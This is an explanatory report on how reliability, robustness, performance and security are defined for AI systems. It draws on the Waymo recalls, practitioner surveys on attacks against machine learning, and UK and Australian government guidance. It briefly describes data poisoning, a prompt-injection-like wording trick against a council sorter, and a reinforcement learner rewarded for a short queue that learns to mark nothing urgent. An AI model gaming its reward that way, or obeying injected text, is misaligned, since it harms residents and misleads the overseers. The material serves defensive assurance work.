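The benchmark in both analyses excludes freeways, where Waymo had the most trouble in 2026. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), from NHTSA, the American road-safety regulator, describes six events in April in which cars drove past ramp-closure signs into planned construction zones in Phoenix. According to the recall notice, quoted in InsideEVs' *Waymo Just Recalled A Bunch Of Robotaxis*, the cars failed to recognise the zones, gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, or both. Roads & Bridges' *Why Did Waymo Pull Its Robotaxis Off Highways?* reports 13 incidents and a recall of 4,000 vehicles.

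Waymo paused its freeway rides, made changes and gradually resumed the rides from late July. Sataua reports that three cars entered an active construction closure near Burlingame on 5 November. In a separate incident, a car tried to get around Highway Patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic. On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred the driverless cars from freeways as an "imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo says the incidents caused no collisions or injuries.

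The 82% figure measures performance, with injury crashes per mile as the metric. It is also evidence about safety, because the failures counted are injuries. If the crash rate is constant, the result can be restated as reliability, with a Waymo car having a 99.3% chance of driving 10,000 miles on surface streets without an injury crash, compared with 96.3% for the human benchmark.

Whether driving into a closed lane is a failure of robustness or reliability depends on how the operating envelope is defined. If the envelope is an ordinary open freeway, a closed lane is a change of conditions and driving into it is a failure of robustness. But roadworks are routine, and a service that carries the public on freeways can hardly exclude them. On that view, the cars failed under the conditions they were meant for, so the problem is one of reliability. The November incidents also bear on reliability,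 because they show that the repair had not fully worked. Nobody was attacking the cars, so this was not a security failure, though it would have been if a prankster had put out false closure signs to trap them.

Calculating a rate from the thirteen incidents would require the number of freeway miles driven or closures encountered. The regulator would need that rate to say how often the cars respond improperly to closures, or whether people do so more often. It could act without the rate, because a single counterexample refutes the claim that the cars respond properly to every closure. This is a robustness claim of the kind Freiesleben and Grote define.

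### A chatbot and a consultant's report

In February 2024, a Canadian tribunal decided *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, in which the airline's chatbot had given inaccurate information about bereavement fares. In October 2025, the Associated Press reported that the consultancy Deloitte would partially refund the Australian government for a report with apparent AI-generated errors, including references to works that don't exist and an invented quotation from a court. Pan and colleagues classify both cases mainly as failures of a technical component, but other definitions would classify them differently.

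| Definition | Air Canada's chatbot | Deloitte's report |
|---|---|---|
| Performance as an average score | Unknown from one wrong answer | Unknown from one report |
| Reliability as working without failure for a set period (TS 5723) | A failure, if the chatbot's job included fare advice | A failure, if the report had to have genuine sources |
| Robustness as coping with change | A failure only if a change, such as unusual wording, caused the error | A failure only if a change, such as an unfamiliar subject, caused the errors |
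| Robustness with reliability as a part of it (TR 24028) | A failure of robustness, whatever the cause | A failure of robustness, whatever the cause |

What failed in the Deloitte case also depends on what the system includes. The language model produced false text, but if the system includes the people who should have checked the references, as the term "AI system" normally does here, their review failed too. Avižienis and colleagues would call an invented reference in a draft an error, which becomes a failure when it reaches the client. Pan and colleagues would count the report as a failure even if its advice was correct, since they judge the reasoning too.

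Neither story includes a failure rate. If Air Canada's chatbot had answered 1,000 questions about fares, one wrong answer would be an error rate of 0.1%. If it had answered a million, the rate would be 0.0001%. The count of errors is probably incomplete too, because some customers never notice a mistake or never complain about it. Even among car crashes, IIHS estimates that around half go unreported.

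Collecting more incident stories doesn't show how often AI systems fail. If published incidents double in a year while use triples, the rate per use has fallen by a third, assuming that people report the same share of failures. If they report a smaller share, the rate may have risen. Pan and colleagues therefore use incident stories only to classify kinds of failure and their causes, and they want incident registries to also publish exposure, meaning how much the systems are used.

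Exposure for agents could be measured in hours of work or tool calls, and the choice of unit can change how agents rank. Suppose two agents that book repairs for a council each make ten unauthorised bookings in 1,000 tasks, but the first uses 50 tool calls per task and the second uses ten. Their rates per task are equal, but the first agent's rate per tool call is one-fifth of the second's. The council pays for completed repairs, so it should count tasks.

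## What practitioners say they mean: interviews and surveys

A supplier who tells the council that its sorter is "secure" may not have a formal definition in mind. Since at least 2020, researchers have interviewed and surveyed people who build AI systems, mostly about security. They usually asked about attacks and defences rather than what terms mean, so readers have to infer the meanings from what practitioners worry about, what they test and whom they hold responsible.

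### Attacks on models and ordinary IT security

In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, Kumar, Nyström and colleagues (2020) asked how far organisations had prepared for attacks that work only on systems that learn from data, such as poisoning the training data. They interviewed 28 organisations, four of them in government, speaking at each to the developer in charge of models and the person in charge of security.

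All 28 organisations said that the security of their AI systems mattered to the business, but most of their effort went into traditional security. One analyst worried most about malware and targeted phishing emails, and said that attacks on machine learning looked "futuristic". Of the 25 organisations that gave a clear answer, 22 did not secure their machine-learning systems. Ten said that poisoning was the attack that would hurt them most. Only two chose inputs altered to fool a finished model, the attack that academic researchers had studied most.

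In *Machine Learning Security in Industry*, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2022) put the question to more people, surveying 139 practitioners. Before naming any attack, they asked each person for the most pressing security challenges in their daily work with AI. They then sorted the answers, some of which raised more than one concern.

| Concern | Mentions |
|---|---|
| Data, such as leaks or safe sharing | 52 |
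| Ordinary IT security, such as access control | 35 |
| Attacks on machine learning | 21 |
| Organisational problems, such as convincing managers of the risks | 20 |
| Privacy | 16 |
| Machine-learning problems without an attacker | 10 |

Many of the answers about data were as vague as "data security", which could refer to quality, privacy or an attack.

Interviews show more clearly how people connect the two kinds of security. For *Industrial practitioners' mental models of adversarial machine learning* (2021), Bieringer, Grosse and colleagues asked 15 people at small European companies to draw one of their projects and mark where an attacker might strike. One participant started to explain how somebody might fool the model and ended up talking about access keys. Another heard the word "backdoor", which in machine learning means a trigger planted through the training data, and drew an arrow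 to the Python modules his software used.

However, the participants drew some distinction between the two kinds of security. All thirteen who mentioned a defence named an ordinary one, such as passwords or encryption. Only eight mentioned anything that would hinder an attack on a model, and some of them had introduced it for other reasons. For example, several had people check the data only to improve quality.

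Part of what Bieringer and colleagues describe as confusion looks like sound judgement. Most participants described a whole workflow rather than a single model, and if a company keeps its training data in a cloud account, an attacker who breaks into the account can poison the model. It is a mistake, though, to think that an attacker must always break in, since the man with the pothole needs only the council's web form.

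Grosse and colleagues found similar reasoning about access. Respondents who dismissed poisoning most often said that outsiders could not reach their training data. This informal threat model is sensible if every insider is trustworthy. But another respondent reported that employees of a partner company, who labelled training data and felt threatened by automation, had stalled or sabotaged the work.

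### Accident or attack

In the same survey, 24 people said that somebody had circumvented their AI systems, but only five described a recognisable attack on machine learning. Two of those five cases were image-recognition errors in self-driving vehicles, and the respondents doubted that anyone had caused them on purpose. Six people considered altered inputs a relevant threat but not a security issue. One of them suggested that the cause might be overfitting, where a model learns its training examples too closely.

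Grosse and colleagues conclude that practitioners do not always distinguish security from safety, which the researchers define by the absence of harmful intent rather than the absence of harmful results. The two are hard to tell apart from a log of wrong outputs, because a wrong output caused by a garbled message is evidence of poor robustness if a resident typed the message carelessly, but of poor security if an attacker wrote it.

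They cite earlier research in which ordinary computer users also failed to distinguish system failures from attacks. That research considered this acceptable for consumers, but the council needs to make the distinction because attackers, unlike people who make careless typing errors, adapt to a fix.

### Whose job security is

Some organisations that Kumar and colleagues interviewed relied on their suppliers for security. One bought machine learning as a service and expected the provider to supply "robust algorithms and platforms". Many security analysts also assumed that popular toolkits such as TensorFlow had already been tested against attacks, because large companies had released them.

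Boenisch, Battis and colleagues (2021), in *I Never Thought About Securing My Machine Learning Systems*, asked 83 practitioners who was responsible for the security of models where they worked. Some, at companies of every size, said nobody was. Others named the IT department or whoever deployed the model. One participant relied on cloud providers for storage and training and hoped that "their default security support is enough".

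Mink, Kaur and colleagues (2023) give the fullest account of why practitioners leave security to others, in *Security is not my field, I’m a stats guy*. They interviewed 21 data scientists and engineers, recruited on a freelancing site without mentioning security. Nearly half had never heard of attacks on machine learning, and only one had ever put a defence in place. One participant said such problems were for "the security guys or the IT guys". Others assigned them to web developers or the company's owner.

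This division of labour would be reasonable if the security team knew about the models. One participant, who built models for a bank, felt protected because the security team would be the first line of defence, but he had never worked on a project with that team. Mink and colleagues point out that a client with permission to query a model can extract information about its training data without breaking into anything. A firewall wouldn't stop this, so each team could believe the other had dealt with the risk.

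The main exception was a participant in military intelligence, who had colleagues with expertise in both fields and saw attacks regularly. Even he said that clients rarely asked for protection and that specialists were expensive. Other participants mentioned short deadlines or refused to give up any accuracy for a defence. The companies in the study by Bieringer and colleagues had similar priorities. Thirteen of 14 participants said performance was on their company's checklist for AI, while only six said security was.

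### Does awareness follow from training?

Boenisch and colleagues described four attacks to their respondents, and 24% had heard of none of them. About 65% considered securing their models important or very important, but they were no better informed than the rest. Awareness rose with years of experience in machine learning but not with academic qualifications.

In the survey by Grosse and colleagues, people who said they knew about attacks on machine learning were more concerned about them and had more safeguards in place. Their knowledge may have made them more concerned, or worried people may read more about the subject. *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* (Kakkad, Chung and colleagues, 2026) found that concern was associated with education or work experience in security but not with a background in machine learning. Its survey had only 12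 participants, some of them recruited at a cybersecurity conference in 2023.

*Expanding ML-Documentation Standards For Better Security* (2025) also describes practitioners' awareness as generally low, but it relies on earlier studies, including the one by Boenisch and colleagues. A recent publication date is therefore poor evidence that awareness is still low in 2026.

### Quality without an agreed scope

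In software engineering, "non-functional requirements" are the qualities a system should have, such as efficiency or safety, as opposed to the tasks it should carry out. In *Non-functional Requirements for Machine Learning*, Habibullah and Horkoff (2021) interviewed ten practitioners about which of these qualities matter more or less in machine learning, how people measure them, and whether they apply to the data, the model or the whole system.

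Some participants did not know the term until the researchers showed them a standard list of software qualities. The participants agreed that such requirements are important, but Habibullah and Horkoff found few established ways of identifying or measuring them. The participants also differed over scope, and one applied the requirements only to the machine-learning part. A supplier who thinks this way could call the council's sorter reliable because the model labels messages consistently, even if the surrounding service hangs every few weeks.

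Practitioners also test for qualities they may never name. One participant in the study by Mink et al. invited colleagues to give his model any input they liked and promised a treat to anyone who could break it. Others tried negative numbers, very large numbers and unexpected formats. These are tests of robustness in the old IEEE sense, which concerns invalid inputs and stressful conditions. But no one had set a range of input changes or an acceptable drop in accuracy, so passing showed only that the model could handle the inputs people had tried.

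### People who build agents

Research on language-model agents has paid more attention to reliability. For *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025), Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (not the Pan, Hong and Xie of the reliability triangle) interviewed 20 teams and surveyed 306 practitioners. Their main results cover the 86 respondents whose agents were in regular use or on trial between April and November 2025.

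Reliability was the top development challenge. The researchers explain the word as "consistent correct behavior over time", but respondents may have meant something else. The definition leaves out the operating conditions and any acceptable failure rate.

In 68% of the deployed systems, the agent took at most ten steps before a person intervened. People did most of the evaluation in 74% of the systems, and three quarters of teams used no formal benchmark. Limiting the number of steps can improve reliability without improving the model, because each extra step is another chance to fail.

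Some teams released agents to their own staff first, because mistakes there had less serious consequences and someone was available to catch them. One team kept old models running alongside new ones because an upgrade could break a working agent. These teams evidently treated reliability as a property of the model, software and people together, which a more capable model could make less reliable as a whole.

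"Performance" is also hard to define for people who build on other companies' models. *Results-Actionability Gap* (2026) drew on interviews with 19 practitioners in fields including healthcare, law and education, who mostly adapt existing models by prompting them and building them into products. The paper describes the aspects of performance they have to assess as "context-specific" and "often hard-to-define", so a single accuracy figure is unlikely to cover what they mean by the word.

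The security problem has changed as well. About 70% of the agent builders used ready-made models without further training, and 17 of the 20 teams interviewed relied on closed models from outside suppliers. A team that does no training has no training data of its own to protect from poisoning, but its agent may read emails and web pages that anyone could have written. Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues report that teams handle security mainly by limiting how agents operate.

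Kumar and colleagues, Boenisch and colleagues, and Grosse and colleagues did not include prompt injection in the attacks they listed for participants, so we can't tell from their results whether a developer today would regard the pothole message as an attack, an odd input or a bug. The samples also differ too much to measure a trend, because Kumar and colleagues mostly interviewed organisations in security-sensitive fields, while the 2025 study looked for agents that had reached real users.

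### Users and the public

Unreliability was the most common concern about AI in a global study of over 80,000 people by the AI company Anthropic, cited in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*. The category covered inaccuracies, hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact) and the work of checking answers. Engineers would call most of these performance problems, because the complaint is about wrong answers rather than a service that stops working after a certain time.

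How much work it takes to check a chatbot's answers depends on how predictable its mistakes are as well as how many it makes. Users who call a chatbot unreliable may be objecting to the unpredictability as much as to the mistakes.

The UK government commissioned a much smaller study of the language of assurance, Thinks Insight and Strategy's *Public Attitudes Towards AI Assurance* (2024). Thirty-five members of the public each attended two 90-minute online focus groups, a week apart. In the second, the researchers tried out specific terms in realistic settings, and used self-driving cars for the terms below.

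| Term | What participants took it to mean | Reassurance |
|---|---|---|
| Performance testing | Improving the product, mainly for the company's benefit | Medium |
| Safety testing | Practical protection, like seat belts and airbags | High |
| Validation | An official, independent check | High |
| Formal verification | Jargon, though it suggested a proper process | Low |

Engineers use "formal verification" to mean a mathematical proof that a system meets its specification, which can be stronger evidence than any number of tests. Participants found it the least reassuring of the four because they couldn't tell what anyone had checked. They liked "validation" partly because the explanation they received mentioned independence, though validation is not always independent.

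One participant thought performance testing was about "things running smoothly as opposed to data security", which is closer to the software engineer's idea of performance than to accuracy. Another would not use a website without a padlock symbol because "it's not secure". Participants generally judged products by brand, recommendations and certificates, and wanted little technical detail. Thinks Insight and Strategy presented safety, security and robustness as a single topic, which participants found easy to understand. This does not show what they thought robustness meant.

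### Three common readings

The evidence is uneven for three everyday meanings that people sometimes assume: that "reliable" means "usually right", "robust" means "does not crash" and "secure" means "IT has approved it".

Reading "reliable" as usually correct has some support, because both the 80,000-person study and the description used for agents connect reliability with correct answers. Neither establishes how often a system has to be right, so "usually" is a guess.

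Hardly any evidence supports this reading of "robust". The practitioners who tried to break their models were looking for wrong answers as well as crashes, and the customer who expected "robust algorithms" from a cloud provider was talking about attacks.

The evidence is strongest for "secure", although it supports "somebody else is looking after it" better than "IT has approved it". Practitioners said that IT departments, cloud providers or clients were responsible for security, and members of the public looked for a padlock. But saying who is responsible for security does not necessarily explain what it means. A data scientist who leaves it to the IT department may still understand that a model can leak its training data.

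### What interviews cannot show

Interviews and surveys record what people say, which may differ from what they know or do. Grosse and colleagues included an invented attack in their questionnaire, in which altered training data deletes a model. Respondents rated it well below the real attacks, but some still reported high concern. Researchers can also suggest answers to participants, as Habibullah and Horkoff did by showing them a list of qualities before asking which ones mattered.

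The people who take part are rarely typical. Of the 1,471 people who opened the survey by Boenisch and colleagues, only 94 finished it, and people interested in security were probably more likely to finish. Small samples also give imprecise estimates. Bieringer and colleagues found that four of 15 participants saw attacks on models as someone else's responsibility. Even if those 15 were a random sample, the true share could be from about 8% to 55%. Interviews on this scale can show that some practitioners hold a belief and why, but not how common it is.

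None of these studies tested what public-sector teams understand by performance, reliability, robustness or security. Kumar and colleagues came closest, but only four of the organisations in their study were in government, and three of those did not give a satisfactory answer about how they protected their systems. The UK focus groups were made up of members of the public, not officials.

Researchers could test this directly by showing a service manager, a procurement officer and an IT officer the same four incidents: the missed reports of mould, the overnight hang, the messages full of typos and the pothole trick. They could ask each person which word applied and what evidence would show that the supplier had fixed the problem. Disagreement about the evidence would matter more, because three officials who all want a "reliable" system could still accept different tests.

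## The definitions given to public-sector teams

Nobody has tested what public-sector teams understand by the four words, but anyone can read the guidance those teams work from. Much of the British wording goes back to Leslie (2019), in *Understanding artificial intelligence ethics and safety*. The Alan Turing Institute published it with two government bodies as the UK's official public-sector guidance on the subject. Leslie wrote it for the people who lead departments and projects, many of whom are not engineers. Under the heading of safety, he sets four objectives:

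- Accuracy is the proportion of examples for which a model gives a correct output.
- Reliability means that a system "behaves exactly as its designers intended and anticipated".
- Security means that a system resists unauthorised changes, stays available to authorised users and keeps private information confidential, even under attack.
- Robustness means that a system "functions reliably and accurately under harsh conditions".

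Accuracy is the only one of the four defined as something a team can calculate. Leslie warns that it may be the wrong measure, and suggests giving serious errors more weight and using precision and recall when the events that matter are rare. This advice would help the council, whose urgent messages are rare.

His entry on reliability combines three ideas: doing what the designers intended, following a specification, and behaving consistently. A system can meet some of these and fail others. The sorter that files every report of mould as routine behaves consistently, and it may also follow its specification, which might never mention mould. But it doesn't do what the designers intended if they meant it to find all emergencies.

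None of the three defines reliability as a failure rate. If the designers expect the sorter to miss one urgent message in 20, and it does, they could call it reliable because it behaved as they expected. An engineer using the classical definition would say that it has a 5% chance of missing each urgent message, and only a 36% chance of getting through a day's 20 urgent messages without a miss.

The definition of robustness depends on those of accuracy and reliability, so it has the same ambiguity. It also requires designers to predict how a system will behave in conditions they may not have anticipated. They can do this with a general rule, such as passing anything unclear to a person, but they can't do it for each possible message. The definition also gives no scale for how "harsh" conditions must be. Leslie's examples are attacks, mistakes by the people who implement the system, and automated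 learners that pursue their goals in a skewed way. A council officer might reasonably think a few typos are not harsh, and never test for them.

The security definition covers confidentiality, integrity and availability but does not require a threat model. A team could adopt it without deciding whether to defend against attacks by residents, by contractors with staff logins, or by both.

### Five risks

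Leslie then lists five risks. The last one concerns reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error to earn a reward.

| Risk | How it could affect the council's sorter | What Leslie suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Concept drift | The council decides that damp in a child's bedroom is urgent, but the model learned from older labels | Detecting drift, and planning how to respond |
| Brittleness | A resident reports a sinkhole, which resembles nothing in the training data | Considering safety first when deciding whether to use the model |
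| Adversarial attack | A resident finds wording that gets a pothole marked urgent | Training the model on examples of attacks, and detecting attacks as they happen |
| Data poisoning | A contractor adds false labels so that a certain phrase always produces "urgent" | Filtering the data, and managing its sources carefully |
| Misdirected reinforcement learning | A system rewarded for keeping the urgent queue short learns to mark nothing urgent | Simulations, monitoring, interpretable systems and a human override |

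Leslie presents the first two as risks to accuracy and reliability, and the other three as risks to security and robustness. Where he puts brittleness is surprising, because he describes it as trouble with unfamiliar events and small changes in input, which most researchers would call a lack of robustness. Prompt injection is not on the list. The pothole line comes closest to an adversarial attack, but Leslie's examples of such attacks are subtle alterations, such as changing a few pixels in a picture of a stop sign.

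To check progress, Leslie asks team members to assess at every stage how well their own safety practices match the four objectives, and to log these assessments in a single document. An auditor could see from the log what the team considered and when, but Leslie sets no score that a system has to reach.

### How the wording spread

By the time the Institute began to publish its later workbooks, Leslie was describing the 2019 guidance as widely used, according to UKAuthority's *Turing Institute produces public sector tools for ethical AI*. Leslie wrote the guidance, so this is not an independent assessment, and it doesn't show whether teams understood what they used. But other institutions certainly borrowed the definitions.

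*Human rights, democracy, and the rule of law assurance framework for AI systems* (2022), a proposal for the Council of Europe, repeats these definitions and adds sample claims that a team might make about its system. The sample claim for robustness is that the team has validated its model externally "across a wide range of environments". This is better than "harsh conditions" because a reviewer can ask for a list of the environments.

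The sample claims for reliability do not mention the designers' intentions. In one, the team understands and controls the conditions in which the model runs. In another, the team has tested the model by perturbing the training data, "to minimise the risk of encountering novel data" in use. The second claim makes little sense as written, because perturbing the data may show how well a model performs on novel data but can't stop residents from writing about something new.

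The proposal's questionnaire is more useful. One question is whether the team will choose which measures to report besides accuracy based on the system's purpose. The example given is a system for which finding rare events matters more than overall accuracy. A team with no plan to do this gets a "moderate modifiable risk factor" on its record. The question would push the council towards reporting recall, even if nobody on its team knew the term.

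Hernandez-Orallo, Martinez-Plumed and colleagues also open *Robustness*, an entry in the handbook of the European trustworthy AI research network TAILOR, with Leslie's wording on robustness. They credit him but define robustness as a "degree" rather than a goal, so a system can have more or less of it. They also add boundaries that Leslie left out, treating failure in normal operation as a matter of reliability and unauthorised access that only compromises privacy as a matter of security. They reuse much of his description of brittleness but treat it as the opposite of robustness.

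Hernandez-Orallo and colleagues count both prevention and recovery as part of robustness. In their example, a support chatbot that is unsure how to answer passes the query to a person. A sorter that passes a garbled message on to staff has behaved robustly by that standard. The wording they borrowed leaves it less clear whether a system that declines to answer is functioning "accurately".

Britain's 2021 National AI Strategy recommended turning the guidance into practical workbooks. "AI Safety in Practice" (Leslie, Rincón and colleagues, 2024), the sixth of the eight workbooks in *AI Ethics and Governance in Practice*, has four objectives, which are reliability, performance, robustness and security. "Performance" replaces "accuracy", although the 2019 entry was already titled "Accuracy and Performance Metrics" and the Alan Turing Institute still uses the two words together when it introduces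 the module.

The workbook has two parts. Participants read about the key concepts before a workshop, then use them in group activities that each match a section of the reading. The case studies are based on public-sector uses of AI but not on particular projects, and this workbook's examples come from transport.

Definitions like these suit group work because people can all accept that a system should do what its designers intended and still disagree about whether a particular result was intended. In a workshop, the two duty officers would discover their disagreement about the broken lift before the council bought the system.

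### Expected and unexpected conditions

The newest British definitions are in the UK Government's *Data and AI Ethics Framework*, updated in December 2025. It directs readers to both Turing texts but words the objectives differently. A reliable system must "consistently deliver acceptable and expected results in all expected scenarios" for as long as it is in use, and a robust one must withstand unexpected inputs, attacks and failures.

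This definition is easier to apply than Leslie's. It doesn't mention the designers' intentions, and it requires results to be acceptable as well as expected, so predicting that a sorter will miss one urgent message in 20 is no longer enough to make it reliable. The council can also list the scenarios it expects, which would serve as an operating envelope. The list would include typos, since residents write on their phones, and floods if the town has a river. Testing the sorter on either would then count as testing its reliability, although most researchers would call it testing robustness.

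The ethics framework does not strictly follow its own division. Elsewhere it tells teams to make sure systems perform "accurately and reliably under unexpected conditions", which is partly a robustness requirement under its definitions.

### Several texts on one desk

A British public-sector team probably works from more than one document. A ministerial answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* lists the ethics framework, the AI Playbook and a cross-government testing framework among the guidance for departments that use AI. These documents use the same words with different meanings.

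In its section on data protection, the UK Government's *Artificial Intelligence Playbook* (2025) uses "accuracy" to mean that personal data must not be incorrect or misleading. If the sorter wrongly infers from a message that a tenant is elderly and stores the inference, that record is inaccurate personal data, even if such inferences are right 95% of the time. The playbook therefore tells teams to treat outputs about people as statistically informed guesses.

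The playbook's account of security is more up to date than the 2019 list and covers both direct and indirect prompt injection. It also counts hallucinations as a security risk, although a model can invent facts without any attacker. One defence it recommends is to log all prompts and block the users responsible for injections. That may work for staff, but the council can hardly stop a tenant from reporting repairs because he once used an injection to try to get his repair done sooner.

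The testing framework began with a workshop in March 2025, according to *How do we test and assure AI in Government?* (2025), a blog post from the government's Central Digital and Data Office (CDDO). *Evaluation-driven approach to building safe, fair and reliable AI* (Boban, 2025) sets out 21 quality attributes. It defines reliability as "stability of performance under varying conditions", which is close to what researchers mean by robustness. The CDDO post names robustness as a core attribute, but robustness has no entry of its own among the 21 and appears instead in the title of a set of tests for stress, uncertainty and attack.

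CDDO's *Purpose of the Toolkit*, a separate risk toolkit, uses "technical robustness" to mean the ability to function reliably and maintain performance, which makes reliability part of robustness. International standards also differ on which of the two properties includes the other.

Boban also gives sample test results, which are much more specific than the definitions. In these, a system passes on accuracy by meeting a 90% target, on performance by answering in 800 milliseconds, and on reliability by running for 24 hours without a crash. The program that labels every message "routine" could pass all three. A service that hangs once every 21 days on average would have about a 95% chance of passing the 24-hour test.

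The samples are only illustrations, and Boban wants teams to set targets at the planning stage, such as for precision and recall. A council would detect the useless program at once if it set a recall target, but not if it copied the samples.

### Defence and Australia

The UK Ministry of Defence's principle of reliability requires AI systems to be "demonstrably reliable, robust and secure" and to perform as expected within acceptable, regularly reviewed limits. *What does Reliability mean in the context of AI development*, a discussion tool made with the ministry's research laboratory, explains each of the three words separately.

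A reliable system performs its intended functions within defined limits, which can include extreme conditions. A robust system handles situations outside its intended design "without failing catastrophically". Whether a condition tests reliability or robustness depends on whether the developers planned for it, not on how harsh it is. Desert heat, for example, tests the reliability of a vehicle designed for deserts but the robustness of any other vehicle.

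This definition of robustness also sets a lower standard than Leslie's. If the council designed its sorter for English and a message arrives in Polish, Leslie's wording requires an accurate result, while the defence wording allows the sorter to leave the message for a member of staff. That seems more realistic for a situation the system wasn't designed for. But somebody still has to decide what counts as a catastrophe, and a companion card, *Measuring Robustness*, refers teams back to the same "acceptable performance parameters".

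Australia's technical standard for government AI instead lists tests. *Statement 28*, on safety, robustness and reliability, has four criteria. Agencies must test response times and resource use under load. They must also test safety measures by feeding in incorrect or harmful inputs and deliberately causing faults, and test the reliability of outputs over an extended period, with edge cases and extreme conditions. The standard recommends, but does not require, having testers attack the system.

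| Guidance | Reliability | Robustness | Accuracy or performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leslie | Behaving exactly as designers intended | Working reliably and accurately in harsh conditions | Share of outputs that are correct |
| UK ethics framework | Acceptable, expected results in expected scenarios | Withstanding unexpected inputs, attacks and failures | Accurate data and accurate operation |
| Boban | Stable performance in varying conditions | A set of tests, not a listed attribute | "Performance efficiency" is speed and resource use |
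| UK defence tool | Intended functions within defined limits | No catastrophic failure outside the intended design | Limits for each system to define |
| *Statement 28* | Tested by long runs, edge cases and extremes | In the title, but not in any criterion | "Computational performance" is speed and resource use |

### Two texts applied to the sorter

Suppose one council team works from Leslie's definitions and another from *Statement 28*.

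The first team would probably start with recall, and would discover the mould problem if its test messages included any about mould. For reliability, it would write down what it meant the sorter to do and look for departures from that. It might send the same message about a broken lift three times, and it would presumably notice the overnight hangs. The entry on attacks might prompt someone to try the pothole trick. The team would test typos only if it thought of them as harsh. It could find all four problems, but only by imagining each one, and it would have to choose every sample size and pass mark itself.

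The second team would have more definite instructions. It would send a flood week's worth of messages in an hour and measure the delay. It would submit empty and garbled messages, then cut the connection to the database to see whether reports still reached the duty officer. It would also run the sorter for a long time on messages that contain typos, are machine-translated or describe unusual emergencies.

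*Statement 28* doesn't specify how long an "extended period" is. If the service hangs every 21 days on average, the team would need to run it for about 63 days to have a 95% chance of seeing a hang, but it could run it for a weekend and still argue that it had complied. The team could also skip the pothole trick, because attacking the system is only recommended ("should"). *Statement 28* has no criterion for ordinary accuracy, so the team would need another reason to measure recall on everyday messages.

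An inspector could check the second team's work more easily, because they could see from the logs which tests it ran. But the criteria only require agencies to test, and don't set a result the system must achieve. Even if the sorter missed half the urgent messages in every test, the council would still have met all three compulsory criteria.

### Plain wording and wording that can be checked

Plain definitions suit a mixed team. The readers of the ethics framework include policy makers and procurement staff as well as developers, and the people who know the consequences of a missed message usually cannot read a formula. A duty officer can still say at once whether a result was acceptable. Plain definitions also remain useful as new risks appear. Leslie's sentence on robustness covers prompt injection, as a form of adversarial intervention, even though his list of risks does not mention it.

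Definitions without numbers cause problems when money or blame is involved. If a supplier has promised only that a system "behaves as intended", it can describe almost any failure as a known limitation, and the council has no agreed measurement to support an objection. Numerical definitions prevent this, but they can also lead a team to focus on whatever is easy to count, such as 24 hours without a crash.

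Using the two kinds of wording in sequence works better than choosing between them. A team can begin with Leslie's sentence and then turn the four parts of Freiesleben and Grote's definition into plain questions that a housing manager can answer: what has to keep working, what might change, by how much, and how much worse the results may get.

An engineer can turn the four answers into a test, and a procurement officer can put them in a contract. The ethics framework already suggests asking suppliers how accurate a system is, how often a language model hallucinates and under what conditions, and which benchmarks they used to measure reliability and robustness. A supplier could answer the last question by just naming benchmarks, but if the council attaches its own four answers, the supplier has to report a result.

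## How a shared vocabulary is built for assurance

Four plain answers are enough for one council and one supplier, but auditors, regulators and firms that sell abroad deal with hundreds of systems and need terms that mean the same thing in every document. Some organisations have compiled glossaries. Other people want to change the terms, or to tie each one to a claim and the evidence for it.

### Glossaries and mappings

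*The Language of Trustworthy AI* (Atherton, Schwartz and colleagues, 2023) introduced NIST's glossary, which aims to give people in any sector a common language for discussing AI. The North Carolina Department of Information Technology's *AI Glossary* takes its definitions from NIST's unless otherwise noted, and the U.S. Department of Transportation uses the NIST entry on accountability. In July 2026, NIST's *Glossary* web page still described the glossary as a beta release, with a final version to follow.

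The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Terms and definitions* takes some entries from ISO and its definition of assurance from the British government. Borrowing definitions makes wording more uniform, but it doesn't show that two agencies would accept the same test. It can also bring in conflicting definitions. ISO's own documents differ on whether robustness includes reliability, so citing only "ISO" for a term like this is not precise enough.

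The EU-U.S. Trade and Technology Council's *EU-U.S. Terminology and Taxonomy for Artificial Intelligence* is a joint list by European and American experts. The first edition defined 65 terms. In autumn 2023 the experts invited comments for four weeks and received 34 contributions, after which they amended 24 terms and added 13. They took the lack of comments on another 24 of the original terms as evidence of an emerging consensus, but this is weak evidence because readers may also stay silent about definitions they don't care about. The experts also set aside comments on "pending" terms, which had no fixed definition in the relevant laws or official documents. A list built this way is least useful where people still disagree, although the experts did later review the pending terms themselves.

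The list can settle some cases. It defines data poisoning as an attack in which malicious actors modify training data to corrupt a model. This covers a contractor who maliciously adds false labels to the council's training set, but not a clerk who labels mould "routine" out of ignorance. The entry on accuracy is less helpful because it describes the closeness of estimates to true values, which suits a temperature forecast better than a choice between "urgent" and "routine". It wouldn't help the council choose between a sorter with high overall accuracy and one with high recall.

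Levene, Adel and colleagues (2024), in *A Life Cycle for Trustworthy and Safe Artificial Intelligence Systems*, wrote definitions of their own and compared other bodies' frameworks. They work at the National Physical Laboratory (NPL), the UK's measurement institute. Their technical principles include:

- reliability, or performing consistently well, as expected, in normal circumstances
- resilience, or recovering from or adapting to unanticipated failures
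- robustness, or performing well in a wide range of conditions, including unanticipated ones
- security, or protocols to avoid, protect against, respond to and recover from failures and attacks

They group reliability, robustness and resilience as "R3" and consider them complementary. For the council, reliability means labelling well in an ordinary week, robustness means coping with typos, and resilience means restarting after an overnight hang. Together, the three are supposed to help a system withstand deliberate and accidental changes to its data.

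This makes the boundary with security unclear. The pothole line is a deliberate change to the data, so it belongs to R3 as well as to security. An overnight hang with no attacker also counts as a security matter, because the definition of security includes recovery from system failures. If the council divided its work under these headings, two teams could each assume the other was dealing with the hang.

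The frameworks that Levene and colleagues compared group the words in other ways:

| Framework | Grouping |
|---|---|
| EU ethics guidelines | Robustness with safety |
| NIST risk framework | Reliability with validity, and resilience with security |
| OECD guidance | Robustness with security and safety |
| NPL's own | Reliability with resilience and robustness, and security listed beside them |

The fourth framework, from a British government centre for data ethics, concentrates on fairness, transparency, accountability and public understanding. Levene and colleagues compared all four frameworks under five headings: governance, transparency, fairness, human rights, and data privacy and security. Neither robustness nor reliability has a heading, although three of the frameworks name at least one of them. A buyer cannot learn from this comparison whether the EU and the OECD mean the same thing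 by "robustness".

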